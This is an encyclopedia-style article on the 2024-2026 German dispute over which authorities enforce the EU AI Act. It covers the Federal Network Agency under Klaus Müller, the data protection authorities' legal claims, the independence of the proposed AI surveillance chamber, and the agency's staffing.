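# Klaus Müller and the dispute over who supervises the EU AI Act in Germany

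## The EU rules on who supervises AI, and the German authorities involved

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. Each member state names the authorities that enforce it. From 2024 to 2026, German authorities and governments disputed how to divide this work among the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), the data protection authorities, other specialised bodies and the Länder, Germany's 16 federal states. The Federal Network Agency, whose president is Klaus Müller, regulates energy, telecommunications, post and railways. A law in force since 29 July 2026 gives the agency the central role but leaves large parts of supervision to other bodies.

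The AI Act grades its rules by risk. It bans some practices, requires openness about others (for example, generative systems must mark their output as artificial) and puts its heaviest duties on high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under the EU product laws listed in Annex I and needs an outside check before sale, as many medical devices do. It can also be high-risk because its maker intends it for a sensitive area listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education or policing. Which annex a system falls under matters for the German dispute because it largely determines which authority is in charge.

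### Market surveillance and data protection supervision

Market surveillance comes from product-safety law. A toy manufacturer, for example, is responsible for meeting the safety requirements. The authorities check toys already on sale rather than inspecting every one before it reaches a shop. They also look into accidents and can order a fix or a recall. EU legislators extended this model to AI through Article 74(1) of the AI Act. In its current wording, given in the European Commission's *Article 74*, every reference to a product in the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation also covers the AI systems within the Act's scope. Software that ranks job applicants therefore counts as a product for market surveillance.

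*Nationale KI-Aufsicht* (Martini and Botta, 2024), a study by two public-law scholars in Speyer for the Bertelsmann Stiftung foundation, describes how supervision works for high-risk systems. As a rule, the provider assesses its own system against the Act's requirements, and no state office tests each system before use. For some systems, chiefly biometric ones, an independent testing body can or must do the assessment. A notifying authority authorises and monitors these bodies. Once a system is on the market, the market surveillance authority supervises it, and providers must report serious incidents to that authority. The authority can demand documentation and training data, and even source code if it needs the code to judge compliance and other checks have not sufficed. If it finds a breach, it can require a correction, have the system withdrawn or recalled, and impose a fine.

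Data protection authorities, by contrast, check whether organisations process personal data lawfully. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), they examine whether an organisation has a legal basis for using the data, whether it collects more than it needs, and whether the people concerned can exercise their rights. For the applicant-ranking software, the market surveillance authority would examine how the provider built and tested it, while the data protection authority would examine whether an employer may feed applicants' files into it. Only the market surveillance authority would have reason to examine a system that balances the load on a power grid and uses no personal data.

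The same AI system can be subject to supervision under both the AI Act and the GDPR. Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected, apart from specific provisions such as one that lets providers process sensitive data to detect bias. Germany could not have taken data protection supervision away from the data protection authorities by naming someone else under the AI Act, so the dispute was over who should get the additional task of supervising the AI Act.

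### What the AI Act prescribes

Article 70 of the EU AI Act requires each member state to have at least one notifying authority and at least one market surveillance authority (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 70*). A state may give both roles to one body or spread them over several. One market surveillance authority must also serve as the single point of contact. In Germany this is the Bundesnetzagentur, whose *Single Point of Contact* describes the role as the sole channel for the European Commission and for the contact points of the other member states.

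Member states had to name the authorities by 2 August 2025, according to the German government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). The government sent the bill to the Bundestag, the federal parliament, on 9 March 2026, seven months after the deadline. Many other member states were also late. On 17 June 2026, the tracker at artificialintelligenceact.eu rated the position as clear in 9 of the 27 member states, partly clear in 12 and unclear in 6.

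Article 70 also obliges the authorities to act independently, impartially and without bias. It is unclear how much independence this requires in Germany, where ministries normally direct the authorities below them. The EU's Court of Justice has held several times that "independent", even without "completely", normally means free from all outside instruction. Martini and Botta therefore conclude that no ministry may direct an AI supervisor or even review the legality of its decisions. They concede that the opposite view is defensible, since the articles of the AI Act never expressly demand complete independence, but they think a state that relied on it would risk infringement proceedings and a second reform.

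Article 74 limits member states' choice of authority for particular kinds of AI system. Under Article 74(3), the authority that already supervises a regulated product also supervises any high-risk AI in it, so a manufacturer of medical devices deals with the same authority as before. Member states may name another authority "in appropriate circumstances" if they ensure that it coordinates with the existing one.

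Article 74(6) sets a similar rule for finance. The financial supervisor is responsible for high-risk systems of the institutions it oversees, but only where the system is directly connected with a financial service. This covers a bank's credit-scoring model but presumably not its software for sorting job applications. Article 74(7) also allows a state to choose another authority here if it ensures coordination.

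Article 74(8) is stricter, and it became the main point of legal dispute. It covers biometric systems used for law enforcement, border management, justice and democracy, and the other high-risk systems that Annex III lists under law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes, including elections. Member states must assign these systems either to the competent data protection authorities or to "any other authority designated" under the conditions that Directive (EU) 2016/680 sets out in its Articles 41 to 44. That directive is the EU's data protection law for police and criminal justice, and the four articles cover the independence of the supervisory authorities, their members and how a state sets them up. The German data protection authorities and the federal government drew different conclusions from the second option, and the law of July 2026 uses it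 to create an independent AI surveillance chamber at the agency.

Article 77 gives bodies that protect fundamental rights access to information and documents they need for their own mandates, even where they are not market surveillance authorities. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text, shows that this power changed in July 2026. It used to concern only the use of Annex III high-risk systems. It now covers any information or documentation under the Act, but the body must ask the market surveillance authority, which has to obtain the material from the provider or deployer (the organisation using the system) where necessary. The body and the authority must also assist each other. Data protection is a fundamental right in EU law, so the data protection authorities appear to qualify, and they keep whatever powers they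 have under other laws to question companies directly.

### The dates, and what the Digital Omnibus changed

The same amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved several of the AI Act's starting dates. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the Act was due to apply. The original dates below are from Article 113 of the Act as first adopted, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*.

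| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain AI practices | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
| New bans on AI-made sexual images without consent and on child sexual abuse material | none | 2 December 2026 |
| Duty to name national authorities | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| General date of application, including most transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
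| Duties for high-risk systems in sensitive areas (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

In the recitals, EU legislators attribute the later dates for high-risk systems to late technical standards and the "delayed establishment of national competent authorities". Germany's slowness was therefore only part of the reason. The most contested powers, those in Article 74(8), will have little use for now because they concern high-risk systems in Annex III, and the main duties for those systems start only in December 2027. Until then, national supervisors will mostly deal with the bans and the transparency duties.

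The Omnibus also moved some supervision from national authorities to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models. Under the earlier version of Article 75, the AI Office could already supervise AI systems whose provider had also developed the underlying model. The new version gives it exclusive competence over such systems, including when the system and the model come from different companies in the same corporate group. It also covers systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine. The AI Office therefore now supervises a chatbot that a company builds on its own language model, regardless of which authority Germany has chosen.

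The exceptions include AI in Annex I products, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and systems provided by police, border authorities or, where Article 74(6) applies, financial institutions themselves. National authorities also still supervise most deployers. If a German employer uses an American company's chatbot to screen applicants, German authorities supervise the employer but not the chatbot's provider. A national authority that suspects a breach by the provider can ask the AI Office to step in, through the single point of contact, and the AI Office has four months to say whether it will act.

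The Omnibus also affects product authorities because it moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, where most of the AI Act does not apply directly. Requirements for AI in machines will come through the EU's machinery regulation instead.

### The German authorities

EU law largely lets member states decide how to organise supervision internally, but the German constitution, the Basic Law, limits how the work can be divided between the Federation and the Länder. Under Articles 30 and 83, the Länder normally carry out federal laws as well as their own, and the same principle extends to directly applicable EU law. As an exception, Article 87(3) allows the Federation to pass a law creating a federal authority with nationwide powers in fields where it can legislate. But according to Martini and Botta, the Federation cannot use an ordinary law to take over supervision of the Länder's own public bodies,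 because control of one's own administration belongs to the core of statehood. A single supervisor for every AI system in Germany would therefore have needed a constitutional amendment or a treaty between the Federation and the Länder.

Product supervision in Germany dates back to the Prussian factory inspectors of 1853, and trade inspectorates in the Länder still do most of the work. Federal bodies handle some fields, such as the Federal Motor Transport Authority for vehicles. Martini and Botta count up to 80 market surveillance authorities and regard uneven enforcement as the natural result.

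The Federal Network Agency, a federal authority in Bonn, already carried out market surveillance for radio equipment before the AI Act, so it had experience with the product-safety model. Ministries can direct parts of its work, and the government's bill would place the section handling AI under the Federal Ministry for Digital and State Modernisation.

Germany has 18 data protection authorities. The federal data protection commissioner (BfDI) supervises federal public bodies and some sectors, such as telecommunications. Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider held that office at the time of the March 2026 parliamentary hearing. The authorities of the Länder supervise their own public bodies and most private companies. Bavaria has a separate authority for each, so the 16 Länder have 17 authorities in total. All 18 authorities work together in the Data Protection Conference (DSK), which issues joint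 positions.

BaFin, the Federal Financial Supervisory Authority, oversees banks, insurers and securities firms, and is the obvious candidate under Article 74(6). The BSI, the Federal Office for Information Security, has experience in testing and certifying technical products. The media authorities of the Länder, which supervise private broadcasting and online media, are involved because media companies also use AI. When the Bundesnetzagentur (2026) announced its new powers on 29 July, it called this division of labour a "hybrid" approach.

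Martini and Botta compared four federal candidates in May 2024, before the government had settled on a plan, and their ratings anticipated much of the later dispute. They rated the federal data protection commissioner as completely independent but without product-safety experience. The agency had that experience, but they considered it only partly independent. They found the BSI and the Federal Cartel Office (the competition authority) not independent enough for the role. They recommended the agency, provided that legislators made it more independent.

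### Klaus Müller

Müller has been president of the agency since March 2022. A member of the Greens, he was environment minister of the state of Schleswig-Holstein from 2000 to 2005 and led the Federation of German Consumer Organisations from 2014 until he joined the agency. His party is now in opposition at federal level, but the governing parties want to keep him. Jendrischik (2026), in *Klaus Müller soll die Bundesnetzagentur bis 2032 führen*, reported on 12 November that the conservative CDU backed a second term for him.

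On 23 November 2026 the Bundesnetzagentur's advisory board proposed that the federal government extend Klaus Müller's contract to 2032, the news agency dpa-AFX (2026) reported in *Bundesnetzagentur-Präsident soll bis 2032 im Amt bleiben*. The government had yet to decide at that point. Müller's first five-year term ends in early 2027, months before the first high-risk duties apply, so a second term would put him in charge of the agency when it has to enforce them.

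## The data protection authorities' claim, 2024 to March 2026

Germany's data protection authorities began to claim a part in AI supervision in 2024, when the Data Protection Conference published a position paper. The European Data Protection Board, in which the EU's data protection authorities work together, issued a statement that year, and both bodies wanted data protection authorities to serve as market surveillance authorities under the AI Act. Martini and Botta, however, recommended the agency in May 2024, and the federal ministries also chose it, even for policing, border control, justice and elections. Most of the dispute up to March 2026 was about these areas, for which Article 74(8) of the AI Act expressly mentions data protection authorities.

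### The ministries' drafts

The previous federal government's economics and justice ministries (BMWK and BMJ) wrote the first draft law, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der KI-Verordnung*, some time between July 2024 and the change of government in May 2025. The draft made the agency the market surveillance authority wherever it named no other body. For the areas in Article 74(8), the ministries planned an AI surveillance chamber at the agency, made up of the agency's president, as chair, and its two vice-presidents. The chamber would decide by simple majority, act with complete independence and neither seek nor accept instructions. The ministries expected the agency to need about 100 specialist posts for all its AI Act work by 2027, plus 29 in support functions.

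The new Federal Ministry for Digital and State Modernisation (BMDS) then took over the project. Its draft of 11 September 2025, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der KI-Verordnung* (BMDS 2025), kept the chamber with few changes. Agency staff would now answer only to the chamber's members while working for it, and the chamber would report to the Bundestag every year. The ministry excluded individual uses of remote biometric identification from the chamber's remit, so the chamber could examine a police face-recognition system but not whether officers were right to use it in a particular search.

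Both drafts explain in the same words why the ministries did not give these areas to an existing independent authority such as the federal data protection commissioner. The ministries expected a split to cause disputes over who was responsible and to leave companies and public bodies with several points of contact. They also feared diverging interpretations of the AI Act, because the data protection authorities concentrate on fundamental rights and have "no experience" of product regulation, whereas the Act also aims at uniform market rules and legal certainty. Finally, they argued that several supervisors would have to compete for scarce AI specialists.

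The argument against splitting responsibilities fits poorly with the rest of the same drafts, which left AI in medical devices, toys and other regulated products with dozens of existing authorities, and financial AI with the financial supervisors. The ministries defended this as a way to use existing structures and spare companies a second supervisor. They saw no supervisory structure they could use in law enforcement, migration and justice. The data protection authorities disagreed, as they already supervised how the police and border authorities handle personal data.

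### The authorities' objections

Hamburg's data protection commissioner stated the claim on 31 July 2025, two days before the deadline for naming authorities. According to the HmbBfDI's *Frist zur Benennung von KI-Aufsicht abgelaufen* (2025), Article 74(8) had already defined the data protection authorities' role in the sensitive areas. All the Länder authorities jointly protested on 4 September, responding to a slightly earlier version of the ministry's draft than that of 11 September. In their press release, *Scharfe Kritik von Landesdatenschutzbehörden* (2025), the Berlin commissioner Meike Kamp said that the German legislature could not give the task to a new body because European law had already settled the matter.

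The Länder authorities asked for market surveillance only in the areas most sensitive for fundamental rights, for which they said they had the necessary skills and structures. They said that neither the agency nor the data protection authorities needed to have all of it, and that the AI Act itself struck a balance.

Kamp particularly criticized the ministry's remark about fundamental rights. She took it to mean that the ministry wanted to exclude the data protection authorities from a very sensitive field precisely because they protect people's rights. She called protecting those rights "not a flaw but a democratic necessity". The Länder authorities added that they had always had to balance data protection against other rights, including the freedoms to conduct research and run a business, on which innovation depends.

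This answers the suggestion that they would neglect innovation, but not the point about product regulation, which Martini and Botta had also raised. But the Hamburg commissioner noted that the AI Act requires supervisors to have enough staff who know AI, data protection law and product-safety law. By that measure, both sides lacked some of the required expertise. Experience with radio equipment is not obviously more useful than experience with data protection for supervising a border authority's risk-scoring software.

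The DSK's *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, dated 10 October 2025, sets out the authorities' case most fully. The Data Protection Conference argued that the draft law conflicted with the ministry's own aim of avoiding duplicate structures. Whatever the German law said, data protection authorities would remain responsible for the same police and border systems under Directive (EU) 2016/680, the police directive. Adding the agency as a second supervisor, it said, would create more paperwork for everyone.

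The data protection authorities did not want two supervisors for one police system. The two would check different things but would need much of the same information from the same police force. The ministry replied that a single authority should interpret the AI Act as far as possible.

The Conference's constitutional objection concerned AI in the Länder's own public bodies. The ministry's September draft would have had the agency supervise these bodies as well. The ministry based federal supervision on the Federation's power to legislate on economic law, arguing that the AI Act is mainly product regulation and that legal and economic unity required a federal rule.

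DSK accepted this for a Länder body that develops AI for a market. But a police force or school authority that builds a system for its own use, or just uses one, takes no part in any market. Its activity falls under police or school law, for which the Länder alone are responsible. To judge whether a state police force may use remote biometric identification, the agency would have to examine that Land's police law in depth. Hamburg saw promise in the planned structure but also told the ministry that it had to involve the data protection authorities and respect the federal division of powers.

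The critics prevailed on this point in the government's bill of early 2026, which let each Land decide by law which authority would supervise its public bodies. That removed a large share of policing and almost all public education from the agency's supervision. Each Land could give the work to its data protection authority or to another body.

The Conference also made demands in case the agency got the main role. The September draft still had a blank where the rules on the agency's relationship with the data protection authorities belonged. The Conference wanted the law to give those authorities the final decision on data protection questions and make their decisions binding on the agency. It also asked for confirmation that they could run AI regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised test environments where providers who follow the authority's guidance in good faith are not fined. The draft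 could be read as letting Länder authorities run sandboxes only in narrow cases, which the Conference thought would keep them away from the universities and companies where new systems originate.

### Whether Article 74(8) allows a new authority

The Länder authorities' strongest claim was that Germany had to appoint data protection authorities. But Article 74(8) also allows "any other authority" designated under the police directive's conditions. The ministry read these words as permission to create a new body, provided that it is completely independent.

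The DSK read them much more narrowly. In its view, they are meant for member states where a separate, fully independent data protection body already supervises the police. It argued that EU legislators wanted to build on existing responsibilities and experience, not to invite new authorities. It cited recital 159 of the AI Act, which mentions the powers that the police directive has given the market surveillance authorities concerned. Only an authority that already supervises data protection in policing has such powers. The DSK added that EU negotiators had agreed to the exceptions for biometric identification by the police only because suitable supervision was assured.

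The recital supports the narrow reading, but recitals are not binding, and this reading fits poorly with the article itself. The data protection authorities that Article 74(8) names first include those responsible under the police directive, so a separate data protection body for the police would already be covered. On the narrow reading, the words "any other authority" would therefore add almost nothing.

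Legal scholars disagree. Jonas Botta, co-author of the 2024 study, reviewed the question for the Bundestag's digital committee before its hearing on 23 March 2026. Botta (2026) wrote in *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* that the German wording suggests an authority that a state has already set up under the directive's conditions, rather than one it creates for the AI Act. But he acknowledged that other language versions allow a more open reading. The English "designated", for example, fits an authority that a state names for the first time. He also cited commentators on both sides.

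Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina in Frankfurt (Oder), was more critical of the ministry. He spoke at a press briefing before the government published its bill, recorded in the Science Media Center's *KI-Regulierung und deutsche Umsetzung des AI Act*. Hacker thought the AI Act requires states to assign these areas to the data protection authorities. He said the chamber might violate EU law and warned that Germany could be knowingly heading into infringement proceedings. He also said that many other member states had assigned these areas to their data protection authorities, which made Germany the exception.

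That comparison shows what most governments found natural, but not what the article forbids. Hacker's practical argument seems stronger. Police forces mostly use these systems rather than bring products to market, so supervising them is less about innovation and more about fundamental rights than supervising companies is. Even so, he understood why the ministry wanted to centralise. France can give the work to a single data protection authority, while Germany has 18, and dividing supervision among them would fragment it considerably.

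The text seems to leave room for a new authority, so Kamp's statement that EU law had already decided the matter was too strong. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. Any new authority would still have to meet the directive's conditions.

### Whether the chamber would be independent enough

Botta doubted that the chamber was an authority. Its members would be the agency's leaders, and its office and resources would belong to the agency. It looked to him like a unit within the agency, and if so, Article 74(8) would rule it out even on the ministry's reading.

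Even if the chamber counted as an authority, Botta found that it failed two conditions. Article 43 of the directive requires members to have qualifications and experience, particularly in the protection of personal data, and nothing in the bill ensured this. Article 42 requires a separate annual budget, which the chamber lacked. He concluded that the chamber, as designed in the bill, breached EU law. Legislators could fix the defects, but he would have preferred to give these areas to the data protection authorities, which already meet the conditions and know the field better. His criticism carries some weight because he still supported the agency as the main supervisor for everything else.

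Pia Sombetzki of AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation that studies the social effects of algorithms, compared the chamber with the federal commissioner. The commissioner is a supreme federal authority bound only by the law. The Bundestag elects her, and she has her own section of the federal budget. The federal government, by contrast, has the final say on who becomes president or vice-president of the agency. In *Die nationale Durchführung der europäischen KI-Verordnung*, Sombetzki (2026) objected that the bill promised independence without explaining how to secure it.

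The appointment procedure alone would not disqualify the chamber, since Article 43 of the directive allows governments to appoint members of a supervisory authority through a transparent procedure. Sombetzki's point about expertise is harder to answer. The agency's three leaders divide its subjects among themselves, and one vice-president deals only with energy, yet she would have an equal vote on, for example, software that assesses asylum applications. Legislators could have done more. Germany's law on digital services requires the head of the coordination office for those services, which is also at the agency, to have relevant qualifications and experience.

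A further difficulty is that the chamber's three members would have to follow ministry instructions in some of their other work at the agency but refuse them in the chamber's work. The ministry had considered making the whole agency independent or creating a fully independent department within it. It settled on a chamber modelled on the agency's existing panels for regulatory cases, as a compromise between the legal requirements and what was practicable.

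The chamber also had defenders, mainly in industry. VCI (2025), the chemical industry association, welcomed it, especially its planned independence. KI Bundesverband (2026), which represents AI companies, considered it specialised and organisationally independent and expected it to promote uniform practice. The National Regulatory Control Council, which scrutinises the costs of federal bills, found that the ministry had examined alternatives, including on independence, and had explained its choice comprehensibly. Richter (2026), a state secretary at the digital ministry, sent this opinion to the other ministries with the cabinet papers in February.

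These are reasons to think the chamber would be useful, and companies that supply software to several federal bodies might well prefer a single supervisor. But these reasons do not address Botta's objections about qualifications and budget, which concern specific conditions in the directive. The government still kept the chamber, and said in the bill before the Bundestag that it had examined other arrangements and found none preferable.

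Botta saw two further weaknesses that would matter for sensitive systems. The bill exempted public bodies from fines, so the supervisor could not fine a federal police force that broke the rules. He thought this, too, breached EU law, because the AI Act lets member states decide how to fine public bodies but not whether to. The bill also had no binding procedure for resolving disagreements between the agency and a data protection authority about the same system. He suggested borrowing from the GDPR's consistency mechanism, which data protection authorities in different countries use to settle their disputes.

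### The federal commissioner's statement of 20 March 2026

Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, the federal data protection commissioner, concentrated on this relationship between authorities when she wrote to the committee three days before the hearing. But her statement, *Stellungnahme der Bundesbeauftragten für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit* (BfDI, 2026), also disputes the government's reasoning. She called the government's claim that data protection authorities lack experience of product regulation a problematic generalisation. She wrote that it also overlooked that the AI Act uses these authorities' very high level of independence as its reference point for the most sensitive systems. She regarded the protection of fundamental rights as an integral part of AI regulation, not as its opposite.

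But Specht-Riemenschneider did not ask the Bundestag to abolish the chamber or transfer its work to her. The bill already required market surveillance authorities to involve data protection authorities where their responsibilities were affected. She found this requirement too vague, especially for cases where a market surveillance authority investigates an AI system that may pose a risk, or has to act against one that complies with the AI Act but is still dangerous. Risks to fundamental rights count in both cases, so the authority may have to judge data protection questions.

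For these cases, she proposed that data protection authorities write and update guidelines that bind the market surveillance authorities. With these guidelines, the agency could deal with simple cases quickly on its own. In complex cases that the guidelines do not fit, it would have to get the data protection authority's assessment and take it into account. Experience from these cases would help improve the guidelines.

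Specht-Riemenschneider relied on a July 2023 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice in a dispute between Meta and the Federal Cartel Office. The Cartel Office had examined Meta's handling of personal data as part of a competition case. The Court allowed this, but required a competition authority to cooperate loyally with the data protection authorities and, when in doubt, to clarify whether it must wait for their decision. Specht-Riemenschneider wanted legislators to turn this general duty into a clear procedure.

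She also asked them to confirm that data protection authorities interpret the AI Act's rule on processing sensitive data to detect bias. Like the Data Protection Conference, she wanted it made clear that these authorities may run their own sandboxes, and she pointed to the "ReguLab" her office already ran.

The Länder authorities had demanded the power to supervise AI in the sensitive areas themselves, while Specht-Riemenschneider asked for binding influence over how others supervise it. The two demands are compatible, and her authority belongs to the Conference that had claimed the sensitive areas five months earlier. By then, the bill no longer gave the agency supervision of the Länder's own public bodies. The chamber's remaining responsibilities included the federal police and border authorities, whose data processing she supervises, so she was the obvious alternative to it.

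Her proposal went further than the Länder authorities' claim in one respect. Article 74(8) covers only a limited group of systems, whereas her guidelines would have bound market surveillance authorities in every field where personal data matter, including hiring software and credit scoring. The agency would still have supervised hiring software, but it would have had to follow her guidelines on data protection.

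## Müller's case for central coordination, 2024 to July 2026

The federal government began planning a central role for the agency in 2024. According to heise online's *AI regulation*, the Green-led economics ministry and the justice ministry, led by the liberal FDP, discussed the basic principles and wanted the agency to be the central body and contact point for AI in all areas not already clearly regulated. Volker Wissing, the digital minister, had said in May that he saw the task going to the agency.

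The government hoped to avoid duplicate structures and to link AI supervision with other EU digital laws, such as the Data Act and the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms. The agency already had, or was about to get, a central role under these laws. Even under this early plan, it was to supervise only the areas of AI that other authorities did not cover.

### Advice before legal powers

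The agency started advising companies in July 2025, a year before it could supervise any of them, by opening the AI Service Desk. This online information service is aimed mainly at small and medium-sized companies and start-ups. The Bundesnetzagentur's *AI Act* page recommends an online tool, the "AI compliance compass", as a starting point for anyone unsure whether the Act applies to them. The tool also gives a first estimate of their system's risk level under the Act.

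Agency staff member Aurin (2025) also introduced small firms to the Act in *AI-Act Einstieg in die nationale Umsetzung für KMUs*, a talk at a webinar run by the Bavarian chambers of industry and commerce on 15 September. His slides described the Act as product regulation and promotion of innovation, though they also listed the protection of fundamental rights among its aims. They gave 2 August 2027 as the date the Act would apply in full, but the Digital Omnibus has since pushed that date back.

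The federal government published figures on the Service Desk in *Zu den Aufsichts- und Kontrollmandaten der Bundesnetzagentur im Bereich der Digitalpolitik* (Bundesregierung, 2026), its reply of 2 February to questions from the opposition party AfD. By 26 January users had opened the desk's pages 50,556 times but had sent only about 90 enquiries, roughly three a week. Companies sent 50 of these and public authorities five. Of these 55 enquiries, 16 were about the AI Act in general, 11 about AI literacy (what staff need to know about AI) and nine about the compliance compass. Only five concerned high-risk systems, and one sandboxes.

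These figures suggest that companies mostly wanted basic guidance, which a website can provide cheaply. They are weak evidence of how well the agency would supervise, because none of the 55 enquiries was a complaint and the agency had no power under the AI Act to investigate one.

### Müller's public statements

osna.fm's *EU AI Regulation Needs Clarity, German Agency Urges*, published by mid-January 2026, reports that Müller warned against drawn-out timelines while the federal government was considering a one-year delay to the strictest rules. He said that "clarity on the rules applying in Europe is crucial" if Europe was to be a pioneer in AI. The article quotes only short phrases from Müller and adds its own commentary, including a warning from unnamed critics that a pause would help the United States extend its lead.

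Müller did not reject a delay. He accepted that more time could help with technical standards and make the rules easier to implement, but he said companies needed to know which rules would apply.

He also tried to reassure companies that feared much of their business would count as high-risk. He said first assessments indicated that high-risk systems were a minority and that most AI systems faced minimal requirements or only transparency rules. Asked about European rivals to the large American language models, he said it was an open question how such a competitor could become profitable, and he encouraged companies to build industrial applications that could earn money. This advice is closer to business promotion than to market surveillance, and it fits the role he later claimed for the agency.

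Companies were also unsure who would supervise them. Chancellor Friedrich Merz sent the federal government's bill to the Bundesrat, the chamber of the Länder governments, on 13 February. In his covering letter, he called the bill particularly urgent because companies and public bodies needed a named authority to meet their obligations. He also warned of infringement proceedings.

The Bundestag's digital committee invited Müller to its hearing on 23 March. The *Liste der Sachverständigen, Interessenvertreter und anderen Auskunftspersonen* (2026) shows that the committee as a whole chose Müller, BSI president Claudia Plattner and Specht-Riemenschneider, while the parliamentary groups proposed the other seven witnesses. Müller's party, the Greens, proposed Botta, the critic of the AI surveillance chamber.

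Müller's own party, the Greens, then voted in committee on 10 June against the bill giving his agency its new role. The AfD also voted against it, but the governing parties, the conservative CDU/CSU and the Social Democrats, carried it, according to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026).

When the law took effect on 29 July, Müller said in the Bundesnetzagentur's press release that the agency would ensure security, protect basic rights and promote innovation. He called the agency "an enabler and point of contact for the whole AI ecosystem" and the AI Act a milestone for the responsible use of AI.

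### How much centralisation Müller wanted

Müller did not ask in either statement for power over banks, medical devices or the public bodies of the Länder. His broad phrase "whole AI ecosystem" concerns whom the agency talks to, not whom it supervises. In the July release, the agency defends the "hybrid" approach in its own text, arguing that the body with the most relevant expertise should supervise and that companies should keep the contacts they already know.

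The Bundesregierung told the AfD that it had considered going further and creating a single authority for all AI systems, possibly based on a treaty with the Länder. It rejected the idea mainly because the process could not have met the EU's implementation deadline. Germany missed that deadline by almost a year anyway, so the objection looks weaker in hindsight, though a treaty among 17 governments could well have taken even longer.

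In a resolution it proposed together with the bill, the committee also called for Germany to keep pursuing a "one-stop shop" within the limits of the federal system. According to the July release, the Länder may choose to delegate their supervision of AI systems to the agency, which could be one way of getting closer to this without a treaty.

### The arguments for a central role

Uniform interpretation seems the best reason for a strong central authority. The government considered leaving all market surveillance to the Länder, but decided that legal certainty and innovation required the AI Act to be applied as uniformly as possible. The Land of Hessen agreed in its comments on the ministry's draft that concentrating most responsibilities at the agency would promote uniformity and be more efficient. A company selling the same hiring software throughout Germany has an interest in getting one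 interpretation of the Act rather than 16. But in fields where other authorities remain in charge, the agency can only coordinate and advise, so uniformity there depends on whether they follow its advice.

The argument for one contact point has limits, because a company active in several regulated fields will still have several supervisors. Hacker, who criticised the plans for policing and border control, told the Science Media Center that it was "not bad" to put as much as possible in one place for companies. But the most convenient contact for a bank or a maker of medical devices is usually the authority that already supervises it, as the agency itself argued in July. The agency offers everyone a place to ask questions and file complaints, which it passes on when another authority is responsible.

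The ministries had also argued that Germany should not spread scarce AI specialists over several authorities. But the agency still lacked much of the expertise it was supposed to pool. In February 2026 the government could not say what qualifications the agency's AI Act staff would have, because parliament had not yet passed the law. The specialists will not all work at the agency either, since the bill provided for 13 new posts at the BSI, eight at ZITiS, which develops technology for the security authorities, and five at the Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health. Under the bill, the Länder and municipalities would also bear about 33 million of the estimated 49 million euros in yearly administrative costs.

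The agency has some experience with digital regulation. Its independent coordination office has supervised online platforms under the Digital Services Act since 2024 and employs lawyers, economists, IT specialists and social scientists. The office's complaints portal received 884 reports in 2024. By February 2026, however, the office had not imposed a sanction on any provider based or legally represented in Germany. The agency therefore had little record of enforcing digital law against companies, although this alone does not show that the office supervises badly, since the task was new.

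Müller stressed the combination of supervision and support. Under the law, the agency sets up a sandbox, especially for small and medium-sized companies. A supervisor that sees new systems early can spot problems before they reach customers, and what it learns should improve its later checks.

The combination also has risks. A company may hesitate to show a doubtful product to the authority that could later fine it, and an authority may go easy on a product that it helped to develop. The sandbox's exemption from fines reduces the first risk, while the second depends largely on how the agency organises its work. The committee's resolution puts some pressure on the advisory side by calling for regular reviews of how efficient, effective and practical the agency's advice is, with performance measures that the agency would develop itself. The resolution set no such measures for investigations.

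### Staff and money

Hessen made its support conditional on the agency building up enough staff and expertise, which the state called an essential criterion for success and acceptance. It gave the example of companies that want to test high-risk systems under real conditions outside a sandbox. The draft law would treat such a test as approved if the agency did not decide in time. With too few staff, the agency could therefore allow tests that nobody had properly examined.

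The German government estimated in its bill that the agency would need 33.2 posts for specialist work and 9.8 for support. The specialist staff would cost about 3.7 million euros a year. The agency would also need 6.3 million euros a year for IT systems, the sandbox and a connection to the EU database, plus a one-time 3 million euros.

The first draft had assumed three times as many posts. The bill gave the agency less to do, because the Länder would supervise their own public bodies, but this may not explain the whole difference. The government acknowledged that its estimate might be wrong and planned to adjust capacity after an evaluation.

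The estimate did not guarantee any posts, and the government left the details to the budget negotiations of the following years. On 1 January 2026 the agency had the equivalent of 3,033 full-time staff, about 12 percent more than four years earlier. Only 34 of them worked on supervision under the Digital Services Act and the AI Act combined. According to the AfD's questions, the draft budget for 2026 cut the agency's total funding by 13 million euros to 303 million but raised spending on staff by 1 million.

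The AfD asked whether the cut would weaken digital supervision. The government replied that the agency would continue to work effectively by setting clear priorities, improving its processes and using AI. It added that the budget changes mostly concerned other parts of the agency and would not affect digital supervision. That answer also means the extra money for staff was not meant for the AI Act.

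Four weeks after the law took effect, the agency still had too few staff for its tasks. Moraht (2026), in *Aufsicht ohne Aufseher* ("supervision without supervisors"), reported on 26 August that the government planned no further posts for the agency's work on digital services and platforms. She described the gap between the agency's staff and the number it had calculated it needed as huge. The gap covers several laws, including the Digital Services Act and the Data Act, so it does not show how many people are missing for AI alone. But work on all these laws draws on the same posts, and the agency is about to take on the rules on political advertising as well.

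The later EU dates for high-risk systems give the agency some time, and the work may be manageable if Müller is right that such systems are a minority. But even a minority could be many systems, and the agency would have to recruit and train specialists before the duties begin.

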